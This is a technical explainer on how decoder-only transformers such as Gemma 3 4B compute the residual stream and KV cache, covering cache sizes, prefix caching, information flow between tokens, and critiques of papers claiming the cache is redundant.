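# What the residual stream and the KV cache let us observe in a running transformer

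## What does a transformer compute and store for each token?

A transformer is a neural network that represents each item in a sequence as a vector and updates each vector with information from the others through an operation called attention. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and almost every large language model today is based on it. The original had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Language models such as GPT-3 use only the decoder, which takes a text and predicts the next piece.

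A decoder-only transformer holds two kinds of internal state while it runs. The residual stream is a vector for each token, or piece of text, that every layer reads and adds to. The KV cache stores other vectors, called keys and values, which the model computes from earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones. Anyone who can run the model can copy both from the computer's memory and study them. Interpretability researchers do this to learn more about what a model computes than its output shows. How much they can learn depends on how the model computes these vectors.

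Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind with about four billion parameters, is a good worked example. Its official documentation lists 34 layers, a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 262,144 entries.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, short strings that may be whole words or parts of words. The set of all possible tokens is the vocabulary. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vocabulary's size is a compromise between capturing enough meaning to predict text well and limiting computation, which increases with every extra entry.

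A token's position is its place in the sequence. If each word in "I like dogs" is one token, "dogs" is at position 3. The model has an embedding matrix with one row of 2,560 numbers for each vocabulary entry. It looks up the row for "dogs" and uses it as the starting value of the residual stream at position 3. This starting vector depends only on the token, so it would be the same for "dogs" in any other text.

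### The residual stream

The vector then goes through the 34 layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. In Gemma 3 4B the MLP expands the vector to 10,240 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them and projects the result back down to 2,560. Neither part overwrites the vector. The model adds their outputs to what was already there:

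$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the MLP output. The attention output goes in first, so the MLP works on $h^{(\ell)} + a^{(\ell)}$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole network this way. With the layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, the final vector is

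$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

For Gemma 3 4B that makes a sum of 69 vectors: the embedding, 34 attention outputs and 34 MLP outputs.

A fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program running the model either draws a token at random from this distribution, which is called sampling, or takes the most probable one. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so each of the 69 vectors that add up to the final vector contributes its own share to every token's score. Ferrando and colleagues use this to trace a prediction back to particular components. Most current models rescale the final vector before the unembedding, so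 the size of each vector's share also depends on all the other vectors.

The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the vector by a matrix, which picks out some directions in the 2,560-dimensional space and ignores others. It "writes" by adding its output to the vector. Layer 5 can therefore add information along one set of directions for layer 20 to read, without the layers in between changing it. Whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Other researchers had often called these vectors embeddings, but Elhage and colleagues objected because they believed the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens too.

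By the middle of Gemma 3 4B, 17 MLPs have written to the residual stream, and together they have 68 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues made the same calculation for a 50-layer model, got a factor of 100, and expected such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret. They also pointed out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same output. The architecture therefore gives no special meaning to any single number in the vector, so methods for reading the stream mostly look for directions.

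The additive structure is true by definition, but learning how trained models use it takes experiments, and the 2021 evidence was thin. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs. They reported only hints that models cancel old information, such as neurons in larger models whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

Nor is the plain sum universal any more. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel residual streams per position, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, and updates them by

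$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $A_\ell$ blends the streams into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ spreads the output back over them, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with each other. In the design that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) takes up, each sub-layer receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs where a standard model would supply their plain total. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes. Gemma 3 has a single stream with the ordinary sum.

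### Queries, keys and values

Attention is the only step in which one position can affect another. It starts by normalising the residual stream. Current models mostly use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a learned scale $\gamma$:

$$\bar h = \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}} \odot \gamma$$

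Doubling $h$ leaves $\bar h$ unchanged. Attention therefore depends on the direction of the residual vector and not on its length.

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head has three trained matrices, and with them the model computes three short vectors at each position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the formulas for the query at position $p$ and the key and value at position $j$:

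$$q_p = \text{RoPE}(\bar h_p W_Q,\; p) \qquad k_j = \text{RoPE}(\bar h_j W_K,\; j) \qquad v_j = \bar h_j W_V$$

RoPE is a rotation that encodes position. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{pj} = \text{softmax}_{j \le p}\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) \qquad \text{head}_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j$$

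If "dogs" gets scores of 2, 0 and 1 against "I", "like" and itself, the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the head's result is mostly the value vector of "I". A final matrix $W_O$ maps the results of all heads back to the width of the stream, and the mapped results add up to the attention output $a^{(\ell)}$ from the residual update.

Serret and colleagues compare attention to a database in which a query retrieves the value stored under a matching key, except that attention returns a blend of all the entries. Queries and keys determine how much each position contributes, while the values and $W_O$ determine what it contributes. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the two as separable, and describe attention heads as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's.

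The condition $j \le p$ under the softmax is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The dot product alone doesn't depend on word order, so the model applies rotary position embedding (RoPE) to queries and keys, but not to values. RoPE splits each query or key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $p$, pair $i$ rotates by $p \cdot b^{-2i/d_{\text{head}}}$, so some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next and others hardly at all. Gemma 3 sets the base $b$ to 10,000 in some layers and 1,000,000 in others. After rotation, the dot product of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ depends on their positions only through the distance $n - m$ (*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, 2025). The model can therefore rotate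 each key once, by its own position, and use it with every later query.

Gemma 3 differs from the general formulas in two ways. Like its predecessor, which *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, it applies RMSNorm to both the input and the output of each attention step and MLP. It also uses QK-norm, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) defines as an RMSNorm on queries and keys before the dot product. The key in Gemma 3 is therefore $k_j = \text{RoPE}(\text{RMSNorm}(\bar h_j W_K), j)$.

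### The grid of positions and layers

We can picture the residual vectors as a grid with one vector in each cell. The columns are positions, in reading order from left to right. The rows are depths in the network. In Gemma 3 4B, they run from the embeddings in row 0 at the bottom to the final vectors in row 34 at the top, so "I like dogs" fills three columns of 35 cells each.

Layer $\ell$ computes row $\ell+1$ from row $\ell$. Each cell in the upper row depends on the cell directly below it and, through keys and values, on the cells to the left of that one. Information never moves left or down inside the network. Whatever the model has computed by row 30 at "like" can influence "dogs" only from row 31 up. The top row has no keys or values, so it can affect later columns only through the token that the model samples from it, which enters the bottom of the next column as an embedding.

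### Why the model can store keys and values

A model writes text by predicting a token, appending it and predicting again. Each appended token adds a column on the right of the grid and leaves the existing cells unchanged, because no cell depends on tokens to its right. A cell in row 0 depends only on its own token. A cell in any higher row depends on cells in the row below, at the same position or to the left, so it depends only on the tokens up to its position. Running the whole sequence through the network for each new token would therefore mostly repeat earlier work.

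The keys and values of old positions therefore stay correct, and the model can save them. Old queries aren't needed again, because a query is used only to compute the attention output at its own position. The KV cache consists of the saved keys and values for every layer and every earlier position. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, generating $n$ tokens without the cache takes work that grows as $n^2$ in the MLPs and $n^3$ in attention. With the cache, the work grows as $n$ in the MLPs and $n^2$ in attention.

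The same chapter illustrates what the causal mask guarantees with the sentences "I like dogs" and "I like cats", which produce identical cache entries for their first two tokens. A program that has processed one sentence can therefore reuse two thirds of the work for the other. Only a shared beginning can be reused this way, because changing the first word also alters the columns after it, and the program must recompute them to get exact results. If attention ran in both directions, every new token could change every cell, so no entry could be safely reused.

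### Prefill and decode

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. A language model performs two kinds, prefill and decode. In slides for a University of Maryland course, Bhatele defines prefill as the stage that processes the initial tokens and fills the KV cache, and decode as the stage that generates output tokens one at a time.

During prefill, the whole prompt is available, so the model can fill every column of the grid in one forward pass, computing one entire row at a time from bottom to top. Only the last column's final vector is needed for the reply, because the other columns' final vectors predict tokens already in the prompt. During decode, each forward pass fills one new column from bottom to top. At each layer, the model computes one query, key and value per head, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys. Both stages use the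 same formulas, so a researcher can take a text that a model wrote token by token, run it through the same model as a prompt, and get the same residual vectors up to rounding.

During prefill, the chip fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas during decode it fetches all the weights and the whole cache to produce one token. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips, needs about 240 tokens per pass to keep its arithmetic units busy in the large matrix multiplications. An ordinary prompt easily exceeds that, but a single conversation in decode supplies only one token per pass. Batching many conversations lets them share each fetch of the weights, but the chip must still fetch a separate cache for each conversation to compute attention. Decode speed therefore depends heavily on the size of the cache.

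### How large the cache is

The cache holds one key and one value for each position, layer and key-value head, so its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

Gemma 3 4B has four key-value heads of dimension 256 and commonly runs with two bytes per number, so its KV cache takes 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or about 136 KB, per token. Qasim and colleagues compare this with one residual vector, which takes 2,560 × 2 = 5,120 bytes, or 5 KB. That vector is a single cell of the grid, and the 34 cells in a column that feed keys and values take 170 KB, somewhat more than the cache entries the model computes from them.

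Gemma 3 4B has eight query heads but only four key-value heads, so each key and value serves two query heads. This is grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a compromise between standard multi-head attention, where every query head has its own keys and values, and multi-query attention, where all query heads share one set. Ainslie and colleagues converted the multi-head model T5 XXL by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then training the model for a further 5% of the original compute. With eight groups, the average score over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering datasets was 47.1, against 47.2 for the original, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. Multi-query attention was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and scored 46.6. They did not compare the converted model with one trained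 from scratch. Serret and colleagues call grouped-query attention "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers and a 64-number key for position for each token and layer (*NVFP4-MLA*, 2026). Learned matrices recover each head's keys and values from the compressed vector. The table applies each design to a model with Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers and two bytes per number. Only the grouped-query row describes Gemma 3 4B as built.

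| Attention design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 8 key-value heads | 4,096 | 272 KB |
| Grouped-query, 4 key-value heads | 2,048 | 136 KB |
| Multi-query, 1 key-value head | 512 | 34 KB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 576 | 38 KB |

Gemma's cache can grow by less than 136 KB per token in a long text, because 29 of the 34 layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. The other five, called "global" layers, attend to the full context. Once a text is longer than 1,024 tokens, the cache grows by only 20 KB per token if the program discards entries that attention can no longer reach. At 32,768 tokens the cache then takes about 0.74 GB, compared with 4.25 GB if all 34 layers were global. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar comparison for a two-billion-parameter model at that length. The cache added 60% to the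 model's memory with global layers only, and less than 15% with a mix of global layers and layers limited to 1,024-token windows.

DeepSeek-V4 shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens, so each compressed entry covers several positions. At a context of one million tokens, the larger version of the model needs 10% of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

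## What is reset between tokens, and what is kept?

The model keeps each token's keys and values after the forward pass that computes them, because it uses them to process later tokens. It discards almost everything else it computes for a token before starting on the next one.

### Two decode steps

If the prompt for Gemma 3 4B is "I like dogs", prefill fills three columns of the grid and stores their keys and values. The final vector at "dogs" gives the scores for the next token, and the program samples, say, "because". At this point "because" is only a vocabulary index, with no column yet and nothing in the cache.

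The first decode step gives "because" a column. The model looks up the token's embedding and puts it in row 0 at position 4. It does not copy in the final vector from "dogs", although that vector produced the token. The model then fills the column up to row 34. In each layer, the new position gets information from earlier positions only through that layer's cached keys and values. The step does not use the residual vectors at "I", "like" or "dogs", so the program can delete them beforehand without changing the result.

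Suppose the program now samples "they". The second step starts from the embedding for "they" at position 5. In layer 20, the new queries are compared with keys from five positions, including the keys the model has just computed from the row-20 vector at "because". Intermediate results from "because" therefore reach "they" layer by layer. The row-34 vector at "because" affects the new column only through the choice of token. If the model gave "they" a probability of 55% and "my" 30%, the program doesn't pass those probabilities to the next step. The last layer's keys and values come from row 33, which may hold much of the same information as row 34, but the new column can use them only in that layer.

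*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, by vgel, includes code in which each call to the model takes the new tokens and the existing cache, and extends the cache in place.

### How long each kind of state lasts

The lifetime of a vector depends partly on the architecture and partly on the program that runs the model.

| State | Usual lifetime | In a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and attention weights | Until the layer has used them | Computed anew |
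| Residual vectors | Until the next layer has updated them, or the end of the forward pass | Computed anew |
| Keys and values | Until the request ends | Computed anew |
| Cached prefix | Minutes to hours | Reused only if the opening tokens are the same |
| Text of the conversation | As long as the application keeps it | Absent, unless the application copies some in |
| Weights | Until the developer changes the model | The same |

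The program can overwrite row 5 as soon as it has computed row 6, so a residual vector often lasts only a fraction of a forward pass. Researchers who want to study one must save a copy during the pass or run the text again.

A request is one call to the model, with a prompt as input and a reply as output. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, later requests cannot use the keys and values of a finished request if prefix caching is off, according to the forum answer *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*. So if a chat application sends the whole conversation with each new message, the model has to prefill every earlier turn again.

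With prefix caching on, the program keeps the entries and looks for a match when the next request arrives. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes dividing the cache into blocks and identifying each one by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tokens in the block and all the tokens before it. The hash has to include the earlier tokens because the keys and values at each position depend on all the tokens up to that position.

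Companies that sell access to models limit how long cached entries can be reused. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default of 5 minutes, or an hour at a higher price, and each reuse renews the period. The period starts when a request starts, so under the default, if a reply takes four minutes to write, the next request must arrive within about one minute of its end. OpenAI sets a minimum of 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models, with 12 hours available at a higher price. Its older models typically keep entries in memory for 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and some can keep them for up to 24 hours. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, always clears in-memory entries within an hour of their last use and does not share them between subscriptions.

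OpenAI's minimum cache lifetime is a pricing guarantee. The company warns that some requests may not reuse the stored keys and values, so receiving the discount doesn't show that the original entries survived. Reuse also requires an exact match from the first token. If an application replaces old turns with a summary, the model has to process everything from the first changed token onwards.

A new conversation normally starts without the old text or the keys and values the model computed from it. If both conversations open with the same instructions, the program may reuse the cached keys and values for those instructions. These contain no information about the rest of the old conversation, because the causal mask prevented later tokens from affecting them.

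### Where information can travel

Within a conversation, the architecture limits what a later token can get from an earlier one. Each layer reads one row of the grid and writes the next, so it moves information up exactly one row, either in the same column or to a column further right. Gemma's global layers can move information across the whole context, but its other layers can move it only within a 1,024-token window.

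The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes the same rule as a program with restricted memory. The memory has one block per layer, and each block has one cell per position. To process a token, the program must visit every block once, in order, writing to the token's own cell and then reading that cell and all the earlier ones. Later blocks contain the results of more computation, but the program has fewer steps left in which to use them.

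When the model starts processing "they" during decode, the layer-30 keys and values for "because" are already in memory, but layer 0 can't use them. nostalgebraist attributes this restriction to training, where the whole text is available and the model can process all positions at once, one layer at a time, as it does in prefill. If layer 0 at each position needed layer-30 results from the position before, the model would have to finish each token before starting the next. Results from later layers can get back to layer 0 only through a sampled token, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of computation can get before the model writes something.

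### Counting the routes

Information can usually get from one cell to another by several paths. For example, there are three paths from row 0 at "I" to row 2 at "dogs", which is two layers up and two positions to the right. The information can stay at "I" in the first layer and move two positions in the second, move one position in each layer by way of "like", or move two positions in the first layer and stay at "dogs" in the second.

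A route across $n$ layers and $m$ positions is a choice of how many positions to move in each layer. That means choosing $n$ whole numbers, zero or larger, that add up to $m$. To count the choices, write $m$ dots in a row for the position moves and insert $n-1$ dividers to separate the layers. Each way of arranging the dots and dividers is one route, so the number of routes is

$$\binom{m+n-1}{n-1}$$

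For two layers and two positions this gives $\binom{3}{1} = 3$. Gemma 3 4B has $\binom{133}{33}$ routes, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$, between the embedding of one token and the final vector of a token 100 positions later.

The pseudonymous writer Janus gives a different formula, $\binom{m+n}{n}$, in the essay *How information flows through transformers* (2025). For two layers and two positions, it gives 6. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) repeats the formula in a prompt that tells a model how information moves through its layers.

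The two formulas differ because they use different endpoints. Janus starts at the keys and values of one layer and stops where attention collects its input in a layer $n$ higher. Information passes through $n+1$ attention steps, because both the first and the last layer count. Replacing $n$ with $n+1$ in the first formula gives Janus's. The essay's example has endpoints one layer and two positions apart, and its three routes match the three from "I" to "dogs". The prompt applies the formula too broadly, to "any two points". Between two residual vectors, the formula would include routes with a sideways move after the last climb, which is impossible.

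Both formulas leave out the choice of attention head at each hop and the choice between going through an MLP and bypassing it. Even so, a huge number of routes need not carry much information. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) finds that the final vector's sensitivity to an input token depends on a sum over the routes between them, weighted by attention. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, prove a similar bound for any two positions and layers:

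$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_d^{(\ell+n)}}{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}} \right\| \le c^{\,n} \left( \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \left(I + A^{(\ell+t)}\right) \right)_{ds}$$

The left side measures how strongly a small change in the residual vector at position $s$ affects the vector at position $d$, $n$ layers higher. $A$ is a layer's matrix of attention weights, the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream carrying a vector to the next layer at the same position, and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying out the product gives the contribution of each route from $s$ to $d$.

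Suppose that in both layers "dogs" has attention weights of 0.67 on "I", 0.09 on "like" and 0.24 on itself, and "like" attends equally to "I" and itself. The route that stays at "I" in the first layer and moves to "dogs" in the second contributes 1.34 to the product. The route that moves to "dogs" in the first layer and stays there contributes 0.83. The route through "like" contributes 0.045, about 2% of the total.

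A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so Lee and Clark argue that something from "I" always reaches "dogs" through the tokens in between. An attention head at "dogs" can't filter this out separately, because it can only weight "like" as a whole, including whatever "like" already carries from earlier tokens. Their bound is an upper limit, so we need experiments to find out what a trained model passes along these routes.

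### Does a model have memory between tokens?

People often describe a language model as starting from scratch at every token: it reads the whole text, predicts one token and forgets everything. In a post about *Latent Introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call it a common misconception that language models have no persistent state between tokens. (Pearson-Vogel writes online as vgel.)

The model uses its earlier computation when it writes the next token. When Gemma processes "they", for example, every layer can use results that the same layer computed at "because". The residual vectors from the previous step are usually discarded, and text outside the current context can't affect the next token. The weights don't change while the model writes.

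One could object that the cache only saves time, because a program could delete it after every token, rerun the network on the whole text and get the same output.

That is true, but the model doesn't lose information from earlier tokens. The rerun first rebuilds the columns for "I", "like", "dogs" and "because", including their intermediate results, and "they" then attends to those results exactly as before. The connections between columns determine what information from an earlier token can reach a later one. Storing the results affects only how often the program has to compute them. vgel and colleagues also accept that recomputing the cache doesn't change the model's next token.

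Janus concludes from these connections that the architecture allows a model to use its own earlier internal states, and even to report on them. The essay acknowledges that whether models do so in practice is a separate question.

### Is the cache a private memory?

In an unmodified model, the tokens and the weights determine every key and value in the KV cache, so the model cannot use the cache to keep things independently of the text. If the same model processes the same tokens at the same positions, it fills the cache with the same numbers, up to rounding. Sampling is random, but the random draw affects the cache only through the token it selects.

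Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 100, keep it secret and reply "Done". If the cache then contains a particular number, it will contain the same one every time anyone runs this conversation on this model. So if the user then asks for the number and gets 37 in one run and 62 in another, the difference comes from sampling the answer.

The cache depends partly on tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI, for example, puts a hidden system message ahead of the developer's instructions, and the developer may add tool definitions. Two conversations that look identical on screen can therefore have different caches.

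The cache also contains information that the text doesn't state. For example, a shopping list with prices determines the total without giving it. If a model has added up the prices by the last item, the keys and values there may encode the total, so the model can use it at later tokens without repeating the sum. Anyone with the weights can recover these vectors by running the list through the model, but the list alone doesn't show whether the model computed the total.

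Researchers can also deliberately make the cache differ from the one the text alone would produce. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered a model's activations while it filled the cache for one turn, which changed its answers in the next turn although the text was the same. Rebuilding the cache from the text without their intervention would remove the information they added. A program that deletes cache entries partway through a conversation also creates a mismatch between text and cache, because the remaining entries still reflect the tokens whose entries it deleted.

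## Does the KV cache hold anything the residual stream does not?

In an ordinary run, the KV cache holds nothing that the residual stream does not. The model computes each key and value from the residual vector at the same layer and position using fixed weights, so anyone with that vector and the weights can recompute them. Qasim and colleagues conclude from this that the KV cache is entirely redundant. Their basic point is correct, but some of their stronger claims are wrong.

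### Computing keys and values again

The steps from a residual vector to its key and value involve no randomness, and the only other input they need is the token's position. Qasim and colleagues write this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H\left(K^{(\ell)}, V^{(\ell)} \mid h^{(\ell)}\right) = 0$$

Once we know the residual vectors that enter layer $\ell$, we have no uncertainty left about that layer's keys and values.

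They tested six models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Gemma 3 4B. During a forward pass over a 24-token prompt, they saved the cached keys and values and the residual vectors entering each layer. They then recomputed the keys and values from those vectors. Every number matched the cache exactly in the five models whose layers all attend to the full context, and in Gemma's five global layers. In Gemma's other 29 layers, which use a sliding window, only the values matched.

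An exact zero is expected, because both calculations apply the same operations to the same numbers in the same order. They could differ only if the program did something to the keys or values that the formulas leave out, so the test mainly checks the software.

A second test compared whole replies. Each model explained why the sky is blue, always choosing the most probable token, once with a cache and once by rerunning the network on the full text for every token. Each of the six models wrote the same 30 tokens both ways. The runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

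Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) got a different result in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. A program with a cache adds numbers in a different order from one without, and because computers round after each addition, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. They gave three models 700 maths problems using 16-bit numbers, and the text written with a cache differed from the text written without one every time. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed in 32 steps on any of 600 problems per model.

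Rounding can change a token when the two most probable ones are nearly tied, but it is unlikely to explain differences as large as those Chodavarapu and Xu found. In Mistral 7B, the vectors from the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.015 after the first layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the main experiment, the average KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was above 10. In the direct comparison of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, it was about 0.11 at 16 bits, and about 1% of tokens changed. Perhaps the two runs in the main experiment were already processing different tokens at the point of comparison.

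They also argue that the difference lies in the cache and not in the residual stream, because copying residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached run didn't bring the outputs closer together. But they copied the vectors at the first decode step, and an uncached run recomputes every column at the next step. After that, the copied vectors could affect the output only through the token chosen at the first step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cache has a separate source of information. The cache may keep the rounding errors of one run, which recomputing in a different order would not reproduce.

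### How many vectors would replace the cache?

Qasim and colleagues propose KV-Direct, which replaces the keys and values of old tokens with one residual vector per token. For Gemma 3 4B, this reduces storage from 136 KB to 5 KB per token. They write that a single vector serves all the layers, but layer 20 computes its keys from row 20 of the grid and layer 21 from row 21, and those rows contain different vectors.

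If the program stores row 0, it can compute row 20 only by running the first 20 layers again, including attention over all the earlier tokens, which amounts to repeating the prefill. Storing row 0 is also unnecessary, because it is the token's embedding, which the program can look up from the token's 18-bit vocabulary index. If the program stores row 20 instead, it can compute the keys and values of layer 20 and continue through the later layers, but it has no direct way to get those of layers 0 to 19.

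To compute every layer's keys and values without rerunning the network, the program would have to store all 34 vectors that feed them. Those vectors take 170 KB per token, a quarter more than the cache they would replace.

The paper's speed measurements have the same problem. For 500 tokens, computing keys and values took roughly 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading them from memory. But the benchmark started from existing residual vectors, so it left out the time needed to compute them. The 27-fold memory saving requires storing one vector per token, while the speed-up requires having the right vector for each layer. The prototype recomputed everything. On the five full-attention models, it exactly matched the normal accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, which confirms that a transformer without a cache makes the same predictions.

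Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *XQuant*, do store one vector per layer. Their method keeps each layer's normalised input and multiplies it by the key and value matrices when attention needs it. With standard multi-head attention this halves the memory, because one vector replaces a key and a value of the same width. Grouped-query attention reverses the advantage. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's keys and values have 2,048 numbers per layer, while the layer's input has 4,096. Storing the input saves memory only if

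$$2 \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} > \text{width of the residual stream}$$

For Gemma 3 4B, the two sides are 2,048 and 2,560, so it doesn't.

For grouped-query models, Tomar and colleagues split the key and value weight matrices into factors, apply one factor to the input before storing it, and apply the rest later. The stored vectors take up as much memory as the usual cache of keys and values, but rounding them coarsely harms the model's predictions less. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 7.74 with the stored vectors rounded to two bits per number, compared with 9.95 with the keys and values themselves rounded to two bits and 6.24 without rounding.

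### Is one row of the grid a complete state?

Qasim and colleagues also claim that the residual stream is a complete state at every depth. They tested this with activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another run to see the effect. They ran SmolLM2 on a question about the capital of Australia and another about the language of France. At each layer in turn, they replaced the French question's residual stream with the one from the Australian question and let the model continue. It answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same probabilities as in the original Australian run.

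This result was guaranteed, because if every vector in row 20 comes from the Australian run, the layers above receive the same input as in that run and produce the same output. The test therefore confirms that one full row determines the next token, but it doesn't cover later tokens.

After "Canberra", the model starts a new column at row 0. This column attends to keys and values from the question about France in layers 0 to 19, and to those from the question about Australia from layer 20 upwards. The model's next prediction therefore depends on both runs and may not match the one in the original Australia run.

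The last vector in the top row is enough to compute the next token's probabilities, but the model can't continue past that token from the top row alone, because no layer turns that row into keys and values. To continue, the model needs the keys and values of every layer, or something from which it can compute them. Row 0 and the text are each enough, because the model can compute the whole grid from either one.

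### Why did Gemma's keys not match?

Gemma's sliding-window layers look like an exception to the rule that the residual vector determines the key. Qasim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how these layers number positions. They say the layers rotate each key according to its position within the window, so if the window starts at position $w$, they rotate the key at position $j$ by $j-w$ steps instead of $j$.

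This can't explain the paper's own measurements. Under the paper's formula, the mismatch disappears when $w = 0$, and $w$ is 0 for a 24-token prompt because Gemma's 1,024-token window hasn't moved from the start.

Numbering positions within the window would also be impractical, because the program would have to rotate every stored key again each time the window moved. *WUSH-KV* (2026) describes grouped-query models as normalising and rotating keys before storing them, with later queries reusing the stored keys unchanged. The documentation of FlashInfer, a library of attention code, gives the same order of steps for Gemma 3.

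A more likely cause is the rotation's base. Gemma's local layers use a smaller base than its global ones, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, and vLLM has separate code to set the local value. If the researchers' program used the global base everywhere, the local keys would be wrong but the global keys and all the values would match, which is the pattern they found. Leaving out Gemma's extra normalisation of keys would have made the global keys wrong too.

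Their accuracy results also suggest a fault in the program. Without a cache, Gemma's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. Yet in the earlier test, the same model had written the same 30 tokens with and without a cache. The questions are a few sentences long, far too short to fill the window. The program for the accuracy test most likely handled the local layers incorrectly. A correct program needs the layer's type and the token's position, but nothing from the cache.

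### Can we get the residual vector back from the keys and values?

In Gemma 3 4B, a token's keys and values in one layer contain fewer numbers than its residual vector. Before the extra key normalisation and the rotation, the model computes all of them with one matrix multiplication:

$$[\,k,\; v\,] = \bar h \,[\,W_K,\; W_V\,]$$

The combined matrix has 2,560 rows and 2,048 columns, so its rank is at most 2,048. This means $\bar h$ can change in at least 512 independent directions without affecting the keys and values. No linear formula can recover the lost information from the keys and values, just as no formula can recover both $x$ and $y$ from $x+y$ alone.

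Normalisation also discards the length of the residual vector. So one layer's keys and values contain less information than the residual vector they were computed from, at least if that vector could take any value. A later layer may use some of the directions that this one ignores, but the model has changed the vector by then.

In some older models, the input text can be recovered by inverting the matrices that produced the cache. LLaMA-7B uses standard multi-head attention, so its key matrix is square. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) multiplied its first layer's cached entries by the inverse matrices and recovered the input embeddings, and from them the text, almost perfectly. The same approach failed on most of the grouped-query models they tried. It also failed in deeper layers, where it returned vectors that mixed information from many tokens and didn't match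 any vocabulary entry.

### Why the text can still be recovered

However, the residual vectors in a real run can't take arbitrary values, because the model computes them from text. Gemma's vocabulary allows about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ three-token texts, which give a finite set of points in a continuous space of 2,560 dimensions. A projection can keep such points distinct even if it has no inverse, much as a photograph of the night sky flattens three dimensions into two and still shows most stars separately.

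Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always give different final vectors at the last position. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the proof looks at the squared distance between the final vectors $r$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

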